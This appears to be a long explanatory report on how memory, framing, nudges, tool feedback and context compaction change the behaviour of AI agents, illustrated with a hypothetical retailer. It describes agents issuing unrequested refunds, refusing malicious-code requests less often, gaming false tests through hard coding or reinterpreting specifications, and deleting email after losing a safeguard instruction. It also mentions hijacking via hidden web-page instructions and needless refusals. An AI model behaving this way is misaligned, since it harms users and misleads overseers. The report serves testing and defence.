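Real customers sometimes ask for things an agent should refuse, so a deployed agent's memory will contain some of those cases. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and used four models with online memory. They controlled by hand what the agent stored from the harmful tasks: only cases where it had carried out the request, only refusals, or a mixture of both. They kept these 50 tasks out of the later tests.

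Storing harmful tasks that the agent had carried out raised its unsafe-action rate as experience accumulated. In the household tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, the rate ended higher than with harmless experience alone. Storing refusals kept the rate down, even when memory also contained executed tasks.

Agents that stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, the mixed store fell between the other two, with fewer unsafe actions than the store of executed tasks and more completed harmless tasks than the store of refusals. Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in completed tasks as needless refusal. That is plausible, but they measured the success rate on harmless tasks, which would also fall if agents attempted tasks and failed.

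For the retailer, a needless refusal would be the agent rejecting a late return that the policy allows, because its memory is full of refused late returns. This agent would get an excellent score on a test set that contains only improper requests. The set should also include late returns that qualify for a refund, preferably ones that closely resemble those that don't.

Memory can also make an agent safer. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the files containing their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each on 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, and for Qwen3-32B the number of successes fell from 16 to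 10. Many popular Moltbook posts happened to be about safety, and Liu and colleagues think the agents picked up their caution from them. One rewritten file and 30 attacks are too few to establish how often this happens, but the result is evidence against the idea that accumulated experience makes agents less safe regardless of what it contains.

### Memories that contain ratings

Other experiments gave agents memories that include a judgment of past work. Shao and colleagues, whose simulated service agent began issuing refunds freely after about 60 rounds, also tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on the same 50 ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had used. When the researchers then asked it for malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its unsafe-action rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter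 of cases, it neither refused nor fully succeeded.

This drop is much larger than any in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the comparison is less well controlled. Before the agent had a memory, its system prompt was one sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. With the memory, the prompt also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successful tasks, and the experiment did not control for this encouragement or for the added length. When the researchers told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently, refusals recovered to 66.9%, so the wording around a memory evidently accounts for some of its effect.

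The refund experiment used 40 scripted cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model read six past interactions, three successes and three failures, and then answered a new customer or patient. The service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had succeeded in the past. In the printed example, the customer asks only about the exchange policy. When refunds had earned high scores in the past, agents would offer an unrequested refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot, because reassurance had scored well before. The average unsafe rate across models was 71.8%, compared with zero when they had no memory.

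In the 100-round simulation, the agent also chose to give refunds that customers had not requested. The simulated customers could only describe a problem or ask about a policy, because the researchers forbade them to ask for a refund, return or exchange. A refund might still be a fair response to some of those problems.

Liu and colleagues repeated the scripted test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases. In customer service, ten of the 11 had unsafe rates of 0% or 10% without memory and 90% or 100% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100%. Effects were weaker in finance, where GPT-5.2 stayed at 0% and the highest rate, Grok 4's, was 60%. In sales, the same ten models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so the rates with memory alone would overstate its effect. Each field had only ten cases, so one case moves a rate by ten points.

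The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at zero in every field, with and without memory, but stored experience can still affect it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, harmless experience raised its unsafe-action rate from 17% to 23% on BrowserART and from 30.1% to 39.0% in the household. Liu and colleagues ran it in its extended reasoning mode, which may explain some of the difference. A model may also ignore a suspicious pattern of scores but still follow a plain record of how to do a job. The retailer should test how the model responds to both, and should test the model it is buying, since every model in these memory tests dates from 2025 or earlier.

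### The objection that these agents grade themselves

One could object that these experiments do not show implicit supervision, because the agents have a feedback channel. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successful runs, and that ReasoningBank learns from runs that the agent itself has judged. A success label is explicit feedback, so on this view the agents took more actions because a judge kept approving of actions.

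The objection holds for the scripted refund cases, because their prompts contain satisfaction scores and success rates, and the models followed them. One prompt that Shao and colleagues print has a simulated customer give a high score only if a sales representative lies about the product. These results are therefore evidence about explicit feedback that reaches the model through memory.

This objection has less force against the harmless-task experiments. In ReasoningBank, a model labels each run, and the label determines whether the software records a strategy to repeat or a mistake to avoid. One printed household note also mentions a "reference plan", which suggests that someone or something compared the agent's steps with a supplied answer. So judgement did help to shape the notes, but only judgement about whether the agent had completed a harmless task. None of the labels covered lighting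 a candle inside a cabinet or any other response to a harmful request, which is where the agent's behaviour changed.

The two memory systems also use success and failure labels differently, but their results are similar. When Wang and colleagues' system runs online, it discards every run that its judge considers a failure, while ReasoningBank keeps lessons from failures too. If the effect came from storing only successes, it should have been weaker with ReasoningBank. On BrowserART, GPT-4o reached 50% with the offline version of Wang and colleagues' system and 51% with ReasoningBank, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 23% and 22% respectively. This comparison is rough because the first system's memory came from 812 web tasks and ReasoningBank's came from 106. Notes about failures also usually explain how to succeed next time, so they still favour action.

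It is unclear how much the offline results depend on labels. Wang and colleagues designed their offline mode for supplied worked examples, and they ran only the online mode on WebArena because WebArena has no such examples. Zhao and colleagues used the offline mode on WebArena anyway, and don't explain how they chose which runs to turn into routines.

| Result | Judgement involved | Does the result depend on it? |
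|---|---|---|
| Unrequested refunds and similar shortcuts (Shao and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Scores or success records in memory | Yes |
| Coding agent that refused less (Shao and colleagues) | The prompt presents the memories as coming from successful tasks | Possibly |
| Harmless tasks, online memory (Zhao and colleagues) | A model labels each run and the label shapes the notes | Partly, but no label concerns harmful requests |
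| Harmless tasks, offline memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Selection of runs not explained | Unknown |
| Executed tasks compared with refusals (Zhao and colleagues) | The researchers decided which kind to store | The difference comes from what they stored |
| Stored preferences that altered tool settings (Dabas and colleagues) | None | No |

Storing every harmless run regardless of outcome and removing all mention of success would settle the question, but none of these experiments did both. The retailer could run a small version of this test on its own records by sending the same late returns, some deserving a refund and some not, to five copies of the agent that differ only in memory. The first has no memory, the second has the current store, and the third has the current store with its scores and words such as "successful" removed. The fourth has a store rebuilt from all past cases with outcomes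 left out, and the fifth has irrelevant notes of equal length in the same place. If the agent grants as many improper refunds with the rebuilt store as with the current one, the labels are not responsible, and removing customer ratings from the records would not bring refunds back down.

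## Testing how wording, message role and option layout change choices

The five-way memory comparison tests the content of the notes, but the text that introduces them also affects the agent's behavior, as it did when Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only. This is an effect of framing, which covers wording, order, message role and defaults. To measure it, a tester keeps the content fixed, changes only the presentation, and compares the agent's decisions case by case.

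### Comparing the same cases twice

Suppose the retailer has two versions of its returns policy that list the same conditions. Under the first, the agent should refuse a late return unless a condition applies, and under the second, it should approve the return unless no condition applies. The tester runs the same 200 late returns through both. The agent grants 30 with the first version and 44 with the second, a difference of 7 percentage points. It grants 26 under both versions, 4 only under the first and 18 only under the second.

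Let b be the number granted only under the second version, c the number granted only under the first, and n the number of cases. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. If the tester had used a separate sample of 200 returns for each version, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing helps because both versions are then tested on the same difficult returns.

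Outputs are partly random, so some decisions will change even when the wording doesn't. The tester also needs to run one version twice to see how many. These random changes go in both directions about equally, so they mostly cancel out in the 7-point difference. But they can still be counted among the 22 changed decisions, some of which may have nothing to do with the wording.

### The same harmful answers as examples and as documents

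In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to study emergent misalignment, in which harmful text of one narrow kind leads a model to behave harmfully on a broad range of unrelated questions. (This is not the Liu group that ran the Moltbook test.) Researchers first observed the effect in models fine-tuned on one kind of bad answer. Afonin and colleagues then found that bad answers in the context can also cause it, without any change to the model's weights.

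Earlier tests of this effect in context gave the model a series of questions with harmful responses, then a new question with the response left blank. Such a prompt exposes the model to harmful text and also sets a pattern for it to continue. To separate these two influences, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two forms. In the first, each answer followed its original question, as an example of how the assistant responds. In the second, the same answers appeared word for word as document excerpts to consult, without the questions. The model then answered 64 questions on a wide range of subjects.

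Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave each response y an alignment score a(y) and a coherence score h(y), both from 0 to 100. The outcome measure is

m(y) = 1 if h(y) ≥ 50 and a(y) < 30, and 0 otherwise

A response therefore counts as harmful only if it is also coherent. The rate for a framing, EM, is the average of m over all responses, and the paired difference is

Δ = EM(examples) − EM(documents)

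Incoherent responses score 0 but still count toward the total. Dropping them would have based the two rates on different sets of questions, because documents led to more incoherent responses than examples did.

| Advice in the context | As examples | As documents | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6) |

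These figures combine ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, and the gap was positive in every set. If framing made no difference, a negative gap would be as likely as a positive one in each set, and all ten gaps would have the same sign only about 0.2% of the time.

Some of the 64 questions touch on quick money or physical risk, so a reckless answer to those might just be advice on the same subject. On the 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or the law, the gaps were still 27.4 and 30.0 points. Human raters who didn't know which framing each response came from found similar rates in a sample of 320. For finance, they judged 31.3% of responses harmful after examples and none after documents.

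In one pair, the question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off friends and family at home to force a faster adjustment, but after the documents it suggested learning some of the language and gradually building a community.

### Which part of the framing matters

Examples differ from documents in several ways at once: they include the original questions, use a question-and-answer layout, and end with a blank for the model to fill. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of finance answers in eight ways, each within a single user message, and collected 128 responses to each.

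| Presentation of the same finance advice | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Examples with a blank response at the end | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Documents without their header | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
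| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. A request to continue had a large effect whether it followed a log or a set of documents. The blank at the end of the examples seems to work as an unstated request to continue. These rates come from one set of eight answers, so the order of the top three presentations is less certain than the main result.

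A request to continue led to harmful responses only when the advice was harmful. The researchers wrote safe versions of the advice, matched in length to within two words, and repeated the test on the 35 unrelated questions. With the request to continue, 54.3% of responses were harmful for both subjects when the advice was harmful, compared with none when it was safe.

Another test was closer to ordinary use. Software searched a collection of documents, half harmful and half safe, and passed the eight best matches to the model. The finance and sports questions were on the same subjects as the documents. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect was weaker on the 64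 general questions, where the finance documents raised the rate from 0% to 4.5% of coherent responses, which could be chance.

The retailer's software could present October's cases as the agent's own earlier replies or as records to consult. Its template might also include an instruction to handle the new case as the agent handled the others. If October's cases include improper refunds, a tester can run the same late returns in both formats, each with and without the instruction.

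### Who appears to have written the text

Chat software labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The role gives the model a clue to the text's provenance, meaning where it came from. To test whether this clue matters, Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the results of tool calls. They then either asked the model to continue the pattern or made no such request. The effect of role on the request is a difference between two differences:

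Γ = [EM(assistant, request) − EM(assistant, no request)] − [EM(tool, request) − EM(tool, no request)]

If Γ is near zero, the request has the same effect wherever the text came from. A large positive Γ means the model follows the pattern more readily when the answers appear to be its own.

| Harmful responses, without → with the request | Assistant's earlier turns | Tool results | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
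| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% → 52.4% | 0.0% → 44.8% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% → 45.7% | 1.0% → 45.7% | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% → 35.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 34.3 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% → 19.0% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 17.1 |

Gemini continued the pattern from either source, while Grok mostly ignored it in tool results. The evidence for Grok's difference is only suggestive, because it rests on three sets of harmful answers and the results narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold after a correction for multiple tests. Gemini's true rates may be higher than the table shows, because a human rater judged all 11 sampled Gemini responses to the request harmful, but the model judge had counted only two of them.

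Without a request, even harmful answers in the assistant's own earlier turns had little effect. This is consistent with the finding that repeated examples can shift a model's answers to questions of the same kind, since the questions here were about something else. For example, twenty improper refunds in an agent's history could make another improper refund more likely without changing how the agent talks about other subjects.

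Many models showed no gap between examples and documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no harmful responses in either form, but they gave only 32 responses per condition. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 5% would produce no harmful responses in about a fifth of such tests. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs, and Kimi K2.5 had a small gap for false beliefs only. Most older open Qwen and Mistral models refused or became incoherent.

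Adding more examples didn't always increase harm. Finance examples had their largest effect on Gemini at two to eight examples, when about 40% of coherent responses were harmful. The rate fell to 7.8% at 64 examples, as refusals became more common. The researchers tested only one series of examples, so the decline may come from the particular examples they added. Even so, a tester who tried only very long contexts could have missed the problem.

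### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

An agent working in a shop rarely sees harmful examples, but it constantly chooses between options that somebody has laid out. A nudge is a change in presentation that steers a choice without removing options or noticeably changing what they cost. A default option applies unless the chooser declines it. A suggestion points to one option, and highlighting makes some information easier to find than the rest.

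Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested wording, message role and option layout in a game that earlier researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets, each containing different numbers of prizes with known point values. The contents start hidden, and the player spends points to reveal them one cell at a time. A good player reveals enough cells to find a valuable basket without spending too many points. The researchers compared eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, with people who had faced the same problems.

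| Nudge | What changed | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The game offered one basket at the start | 51% chose it without the nudge, 88% with it | 89% to 100% with it |
| Early suggestion | The game recommended a random basket and revealed its largest cell | 37% accepted | 62% to 99% |
| Late suggestion | The game offered an extra basket after the player had chosen | 34% switched | Two models at 13% and 15%, most above people |
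| Highlighting | Cells for one prize cost 1 point instead of 3 | 58% looked there first without the nudge, 81% with it | Three models at 88% to 98%, most others below people |

"Hypersensitive" fairly describes how the models responded to early suggestions, which every model accepted more often than people did. It fits their responses to the other nudges less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the default about as often as people did, and most models were less likely than people to look at the highlighted prize first. But people adjusted more when the nudge was unhelpful. They were less likely to look at the highlighted prize when it wasn't worth checking, while the models kept looking there. Models also accepted late suggestions that were worse than the basket they had already picked.

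Results also depend on how a tester measures acceptance. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default when the game first offered it, unless it had seen examples of human play. However, it often chose the same basket after looking at some cells. Counting only immediate acceptances would make this model look unaffected by defaults.

Following a nudge can be a good strategy. The default was the basket with the most prizes, which was often a good choice, and accepting it saved the cost of looking. GPT-4o's average rose from 163 points without the default to 180 with it, while people's rose from 161 to 175. Early suggestions lowered GPT-4o's score. It matched people at 171 points without them, but no model earned more than 159 with them. The retailer therefore can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether a nudge is costing it money.

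The models remained sensitive to the nudges when the researchers asked them to reason step by step and, in a separate condition, when they were given 12 example games played by people. Step-by-step reasoning changed some choices, and the examples made some models search more like people. These were early models, and all but o3-mini had little built-in reasoning, so newer models need a separate test.

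### Agents in shops built for people

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models as agents in a simulated web shop. Their software intercepts each page before the agent reads it and adds one line below a product's title, such as a claim that experts recommend it. Each agent chose between two similar products with no added line, with the line on the first product, and with the line on the second. The researchers ran further trials with products that had equal ratings, then equal ratings and prices.

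For 30 people who faced the same choices, the added lines changed the probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points on average. A lower price changed it by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the viewing order by 4. Across the same factors, some agents' choices moved by more than 90 points. Some of the ten added lines changed the offer itself, for example by offering two items for the price of one or ruling out returns. Any careful buyer would take those terms into account, so the response to all ten lines together overstates how much the agents respond to presentation alone.

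*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that operate a web browser by reading pages and clicking. Each of 3,600 agents bought groceries for a meal, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. The shop had three layouts: a neutral one, one with a product already selected, and one with a label saying a product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The nudge favoured one product in each pair for half the agents and the other product for the rest. This cancels out any natural preference for a product, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the favoured product half the time.

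The researchers ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with its reasoning switched off and with high reasoning effort.

| Share choosing the favoured product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral layout | about 50% | about 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer-satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the label, but models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, which removed the effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time, up from 91%. A higher reasoning setting is therefore not a general protection against nudges.

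These shares show that a nudge can decide a close choice, but not how much an agent would give up to follow it. The agents saw a picture and a short description of each product, and the shopper had given them no preferences. An agent with no other reason to prefer one loaf of bread over another loses nothing by keeping the one already in the basket. To find out what a nudge can override, the retailer would need to attach it to the worse product, such as one priced above the shopper's stated budget.

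*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated almost the same shop experiment with a new kind of model that generates no text. A decision model reads the situation and a list of possible actions and gives each action a probability, and the software carries out the most probable one. Over 600 runs for each of three such models, the models chose the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases and the labelled product in 75% to 96%. Without a nudge, the figure was 47% to 49%. Defaults had a stronger effect than labels on all three models, the reverse of the result for text-generating agents. The researchers had to adapt the task and the browser software for these models, so small differences between the two experiments mean little.

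Developers mostly use decision models as cheap components inside larger systems, for instance to route a request to the right tool. If the retailer replaced its agent's refund step with a decision model, a refund form with "approve" already selected could influence the choice more. A decision model also can't follow an instruction to think again before it chooses, since it produces no intermediate text.

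### Listings that became easier for a model to sort

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the presentation. On a real marketplace, sellers write the listings and may change them as more buyers use AI. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for such a change on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. Sellers might create one unintentionally by copying listings that sell well.

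Their measure is usable information, the amount by which a text helps a particular kind of reader predict a decision. If X is the listing and Y is the decision, then

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the best predictor's average uncertainty, in bits, about the decision without the listing, and H(Y | X) is its average uncertainty with the listing. The best predictor comes from a chosen family, such as versions of one language model, so the result depends on who or what reads the listing. Encrypting a listing leaves the total information in it unchanged, but a shopper or a language model can no longer use any of it.

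For a single listing, the value is

log₂ p(decision | listing) − log₂ p(decision | no listing)

If a predictor gives the actual decision a probability of 50% without the listing and 80% with it, the listing contributes log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the listing lowers the probability to 30%, it contributes −0.74 bits.

Frey and Ethayarajh applied this to more than six million Etsy listings, about one million of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or pass on each listing, then balanced the sample so that a guess without the listing would be right half the time. They trained one copy of a small Llama model to predict these decisions from the listing's text and another to predict them with no text. They then compared the two copies on listings outside the training set to measure the usable information, separately for listings from before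 and after the release.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the model's decision, and later listings contained 0.143 bits more. A balanced yes-or-no decision holds at most 1 bit, so this was 40% of the largest possible increase. The amount of usable information stayed flat before the release, jumped afterwards, declined for about a year, and rose again after ChatGPT became able to search live web pages in October 2024.

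Several checks argue against simple explanations:

- Controls for price, reviews, ratings and discounts reduced the increase only to 0.117 bits.
- Rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted copywriting doesn't explain much of it.
- Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no increase over the same period.
- For human readers, usable information changed by −0.015 bits, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014.

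The human result matters because better listings should have helped both people and machines. It is less direct than the machine result because participants estimated how well someone else could predict their choice from the listing.

The data can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. The increase of 0.143 bits may mean that agents select attractive products more predictably, reject unattractive ones more predictably, or both, so it doesn't imply that they select more products. The finding is still a reason for buyers whose agents compare products to test them with recent listings. Sellers may rewrite their pages between one December and the next, so old test results may not show how an agent responds to the current text, even if its weights haven't changed.

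### When a different decision is the right one

Most of this evidence is open to the objection that people choose their words for a reason, and a good agent should respond to them. A user who asks a model to continue a pattern wants something different from a user who asks it to check a document. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts their main interaction, since following examples leads to harm only when the examples are harmful. They also acknowledge that the two framings assign different tasks to the same text.

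The objection explains the results well when the prompt asks the model to continue, but it is less convincing when the examples come without an explicit request. Someone who asks how to cope with loneliness abroad has given no sign of wanting reckless advice, even if the context contains reckless advice about investments. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also did not become harmful when given the examples in these small tests, so a capable model doesn't seem to need this fault to understand instructions.

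An agent can also respond to framing too little. Text in a tool result should usually carry less authority than a user's instruction, so Grok, which treats the two differently, is closer to what an operator would want than Gemini, which treats them similarly. An agent that ignored roles, order and wording altogether would lose information it needs. On nudges, Halimeh and colleagues similarly argue that agents need to separate information relevant to the task from cues that merely persuade, and that more reasoning alone is unlikely to achieve this.

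A useful criterion is whether a user would endorse the difference if she had seen both presentations and both decisions, and knew who wrote the text and what it implies. The sensitivity to presentation is legitimate if she would say the decisions should differ, but not if she would want the same decision both times.

| Difference in presentation | Would an informed user endorse a different decision? |
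|---|---|
| The user asks for the same style as earlier emails, or only for a check of their facts | Yes, these are different tasks |
| Bad investment advice appears as examples or as documents, and the question is about loneliness | No |
| A request comes from the user or from text inside a tool result | Usually, because the tool result has less authority |
| The customer's usual coffee is preselected, or the shop has preselected its most profitable one | Yes, because only the first default reflects the customer's preference |
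| A listing adds that the product cannot be returned | Yes, this is a term of the sale |
| Two equivalent products swap places on the page | No |

A test can't classify a layout as harmless or harmful by its appearance. In the coffee example, the two defaults look identical on the screen but differ in who set them and why. If the agent has no other way of knowing this, the page or the prompt must include the information before the retailer can expect the agent to respond differently.

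Whether an agent should respond to a cue and how strongly it should respond are separate questions. A customer may be happy for a satisfaction label to settle a choice between two similar cartons of milk, but not for it to outweigh her budget. In a test relevant to this question, Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave agents short descriptions of a user, for example that she is on a tight budget or doesn't trust expert recommendations, and then showed the agents the same product pairs. An agent that has been told its user distrusts experts but still follows the experts' label is making a choice the user would not endorse.

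The criterion is harder to apply when the people involved want different things. If a customer wants a refund and the retailer wants to avoid giving one, each would endorse almost any wording that gets the result they want. For a returns policy, the relevant informed user is the manager who set it, within the limits of consumer law and what the shop has promised its customers. For a shopping agent, it is the customer, so a seller's approval of a nudge doesn't count.

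The manager should decide before the test which pairs ought to receive the same decision, so that the results don't influence that judgement. The two returns policies, for example, are logically equivalent whenever the evidence settles whether a condition applies. When the evidence is missing, a reasonable clerk could read "approve unless" as an instruction to give the customer the benefit of the doubt. Suppose that 15 of the 22 changed decisions involved returns with clear evidence and 7 involved returns without it. The 15 are faults, apart from the few that would have changed between two runs of the same version. The other 7 may be correct readings of a policy that the manager hadn't realised was ambiguous, and the manager can fix that by writing down who gets the benefit of the doubt.

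## Tracing influence through tool results, files, summaries and other agents

The manager can fix an ambiguous returns policy because the retailer wrote it. But much of what an agent reads comes from other people, other software or the agent's own earlier work, and a mistake in this text can affect decisions long after it was written. To trace a mistake's influence, the retailer needs a list of the agent's sources and a record of what the agent read before each decision. The coding agent that maintains the retailer's returns page is a good example because it reads from more places than the customer-service agent.

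### A source inventory for one coding agent

The inventory should start from logs, since design documents list only the planned sources. An engineer takes a few dozen recent sessions, saves everything the model read at each step, and marks where each passage came from. For each source, she records who can write to it, how long the text lasts and who inspects it. The entries below describe an imaginary but plausible set-up.

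| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The supplier and the retailer's engineers | Until somebody edits it | An engineer reviews each edit |
| Code, comments and instruction files in the repository | Engineers, contractors and the agent | Often years | Reviewers read changed code, but often skip comments |
| Bug reports | Any customer | Until somebody deletes them | Support staff read the titles |
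| Test results | Whoever wrote the tests, including the agent | One session, though the tests last for years | Nobody, unless a release fails |
| Documentation and other web pages | Strangers | Outside the retailer's control | Nobody |
| Shared server for installing software | Every agent and program with access | Until somebody clears it | Nobody reads it as text |
| Summary of the session so far | A language model | The rest of the session | Nobody |
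| Messages from other agents | Those agents, and anyone whose text they repeat | One task, or longer if the agent saves them | Nobody, unless something breaks |
| Notes from earlier tasks | The agent | Until somebody deletes them | Nobody |

Finding out who can write to a source usually takes the longest, because the immediate author may be repeating somebody else. Suppose a customer claims in a complaint that the 30-day limit no longer applies. The customer-service agent summarises the complaint for the coding agent, which then reads the claim in a message from another of the retailer's own systems. The engineer has to follow each source back until she reaches a known person or a place where strangers can write.

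The inventory also shows which sessions can affect each other, because one session can influence another if it can write to a store that the other later reads. Agents can therefore affect each other even if nobody gave them a way to exchange messages. The engineer should first check the stores that the agent can write to, that outlast the session and that nobody inspects. In this case, those are the notes and the shared server.

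The inventory shows only that an influence is possible. To find out whether a passage changed a decision, the engineer restarts the session just before the decision, several times with the passage and several times without it. She can also insert the passage into a session that never contained it. These two tests can give different results. If the agent has already repeated the passage's content in its own replies, removing the original may change nothing, even though the passage started the problem.

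### Test results as feedback during a task

A coding agent usually works in a loop. It writes a program, the software runs some tests on it, and the results enter the context before the agent writes the next version. With o₀ as the task, a₀ as the first program and o₁ as the first test result, the context at step t is

s_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t)

and the model draws its next program from π(a_t | s_t). Each result changes s_t, so a wrong one can steer every later version of the program.

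In-context reward hacking happens when a model with fixed weights adapts its output to a flawed signal in its context, at the expense of what the user wanted. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, mainly present a method for training coding models, but they also tested for this fault. In each of 184 programming problems with several visible tests, they swapped the expected answers of two visible tests whose answers differed. The other visible tests stayed correct, as did the hidden tests used for scoring. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed.

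A correct program fails only the two false tests. The model can keep the program, but these false failures give the model a reason to change it.

All six models scored lower after receiving feedback than on their first attempt. Most dropped furthest at the first revision and didn't recover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over later turns, although it kept improving on the original problems with correct tests. GPT-5 went back and forth because it tended to satisfy the latest result and then undo the change when a correct test appeared. A version of the small model Qwen3 8B that the researchers had trained on coding fell from 47.0% of problems solved to 41.4% by the last turn.

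Chen and colleagues sorted the bad revisions into three main kinds. Suppose the retailer's specification allows returns for 30 days, and a false test expects the program to accept a return on day 45.

- In hard coding, the agent adds a special case for the exact input in the test.
- In logic overfitting, it changes a general rule to fit the test, for instance by extending the limit to 45 days.
- In semantic drifting, it reinterprets the specification, for instance by deciding that the 30 days start at delivery and not at purchase.

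Semantic drifting accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors in most models. It's the hardest kind for a reviewer to notice, since the resulting program looks like a sensible reading of the task. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 hand-checked examples. GPT-5's own bad revisions came from 30 of the 184 problems and Claude's from 57.

Training made the fault worse or better depending on the examples used. Ordinary training on coding raised the number of bad revisions by Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, though some of that increase may have occurred because the improved model had more correct programs to spoil. When the researchers added examples with false test results to the training, the number fell to 85, and the score on the altered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the turns. However, the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of coding problems,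 apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on correct feedback.

The experiment studied explicit feedback, since a failed test is an evaluation of a program, like the ratings in the service agent's memory. Directory listings, old logs and documentation pages in the same loop also change what the agent does next, though they don't evaluate anything. The models also couldn't change or remove tests, so the experiment can't show how often a model would tell its user that a test was wrong. The retailer can measure this by swapping two expected answers in a copy of its repository and counting how often the agent reports the conflict.

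### Summaries that replace the record

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction keeps a long task going by replacing the older part of the context with a summary, which a language model usually writes. From then on, the agent works from the summary and may have no access to the original.

An agent can lose an instruction it was given. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, said she had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. She had told it to check with her before acting, but it lost that instruction when its software compacted the context.

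An instruction that is likely to survive one compaction may still be lost over many. If it survives each compaction independently with probability q, it survives n compactions with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Putting standing rules in the system prompt avoids this loss if the software adds the prompt again after every compaction.

A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. "I couldn't find a permitted fix, so there may not be one" might become "no permitted fix exists". The agent then treats this as established and no longer sees the failed attempts that would show how weak the evidence was. Later summaries may repeat the claim. Compaction doesn't reliably clear earlier influences, as Ding and colleagues found with persona drift.

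An engineer can check how accurately compaction preserves information by planting a few marked items in a session: a prohibition, an expired permission, a guess and a claim that the user later withdrew. She then triggers compaction and compares the summary with her list of planted items. She should count both missing items and guesses restated as facts as errors. Repeating the test after several compactions shows whether the errors accumulate.

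### Repositories, messages and web pages

A shared repository can pass on a decision without the reasons for it. If one session disables a slow test and leaves a comment saying that the test is unreliable, a later session may treat disabling tests as the project's normal practice. The person reviewing the later session's change sees only the new lines. Several such changes could each look harmless but together remove an important check.

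Messages between agents can contain requests as well as information, and the receiving agent has to decide how much authority to give them. The framing experiments showed that models differ in how they treat text from other sources. A message may also omit the source of its claims, as with the customer's complaint about the 30-day limit.

Public web pages have the most possible writers, and their text can change between visits. If the engineer saves only a page's address, she may later find different text there and wrongly rule the page out as a cause. The log should therefore contain the text the agent received, along with the time and the source.

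### Continuation tests

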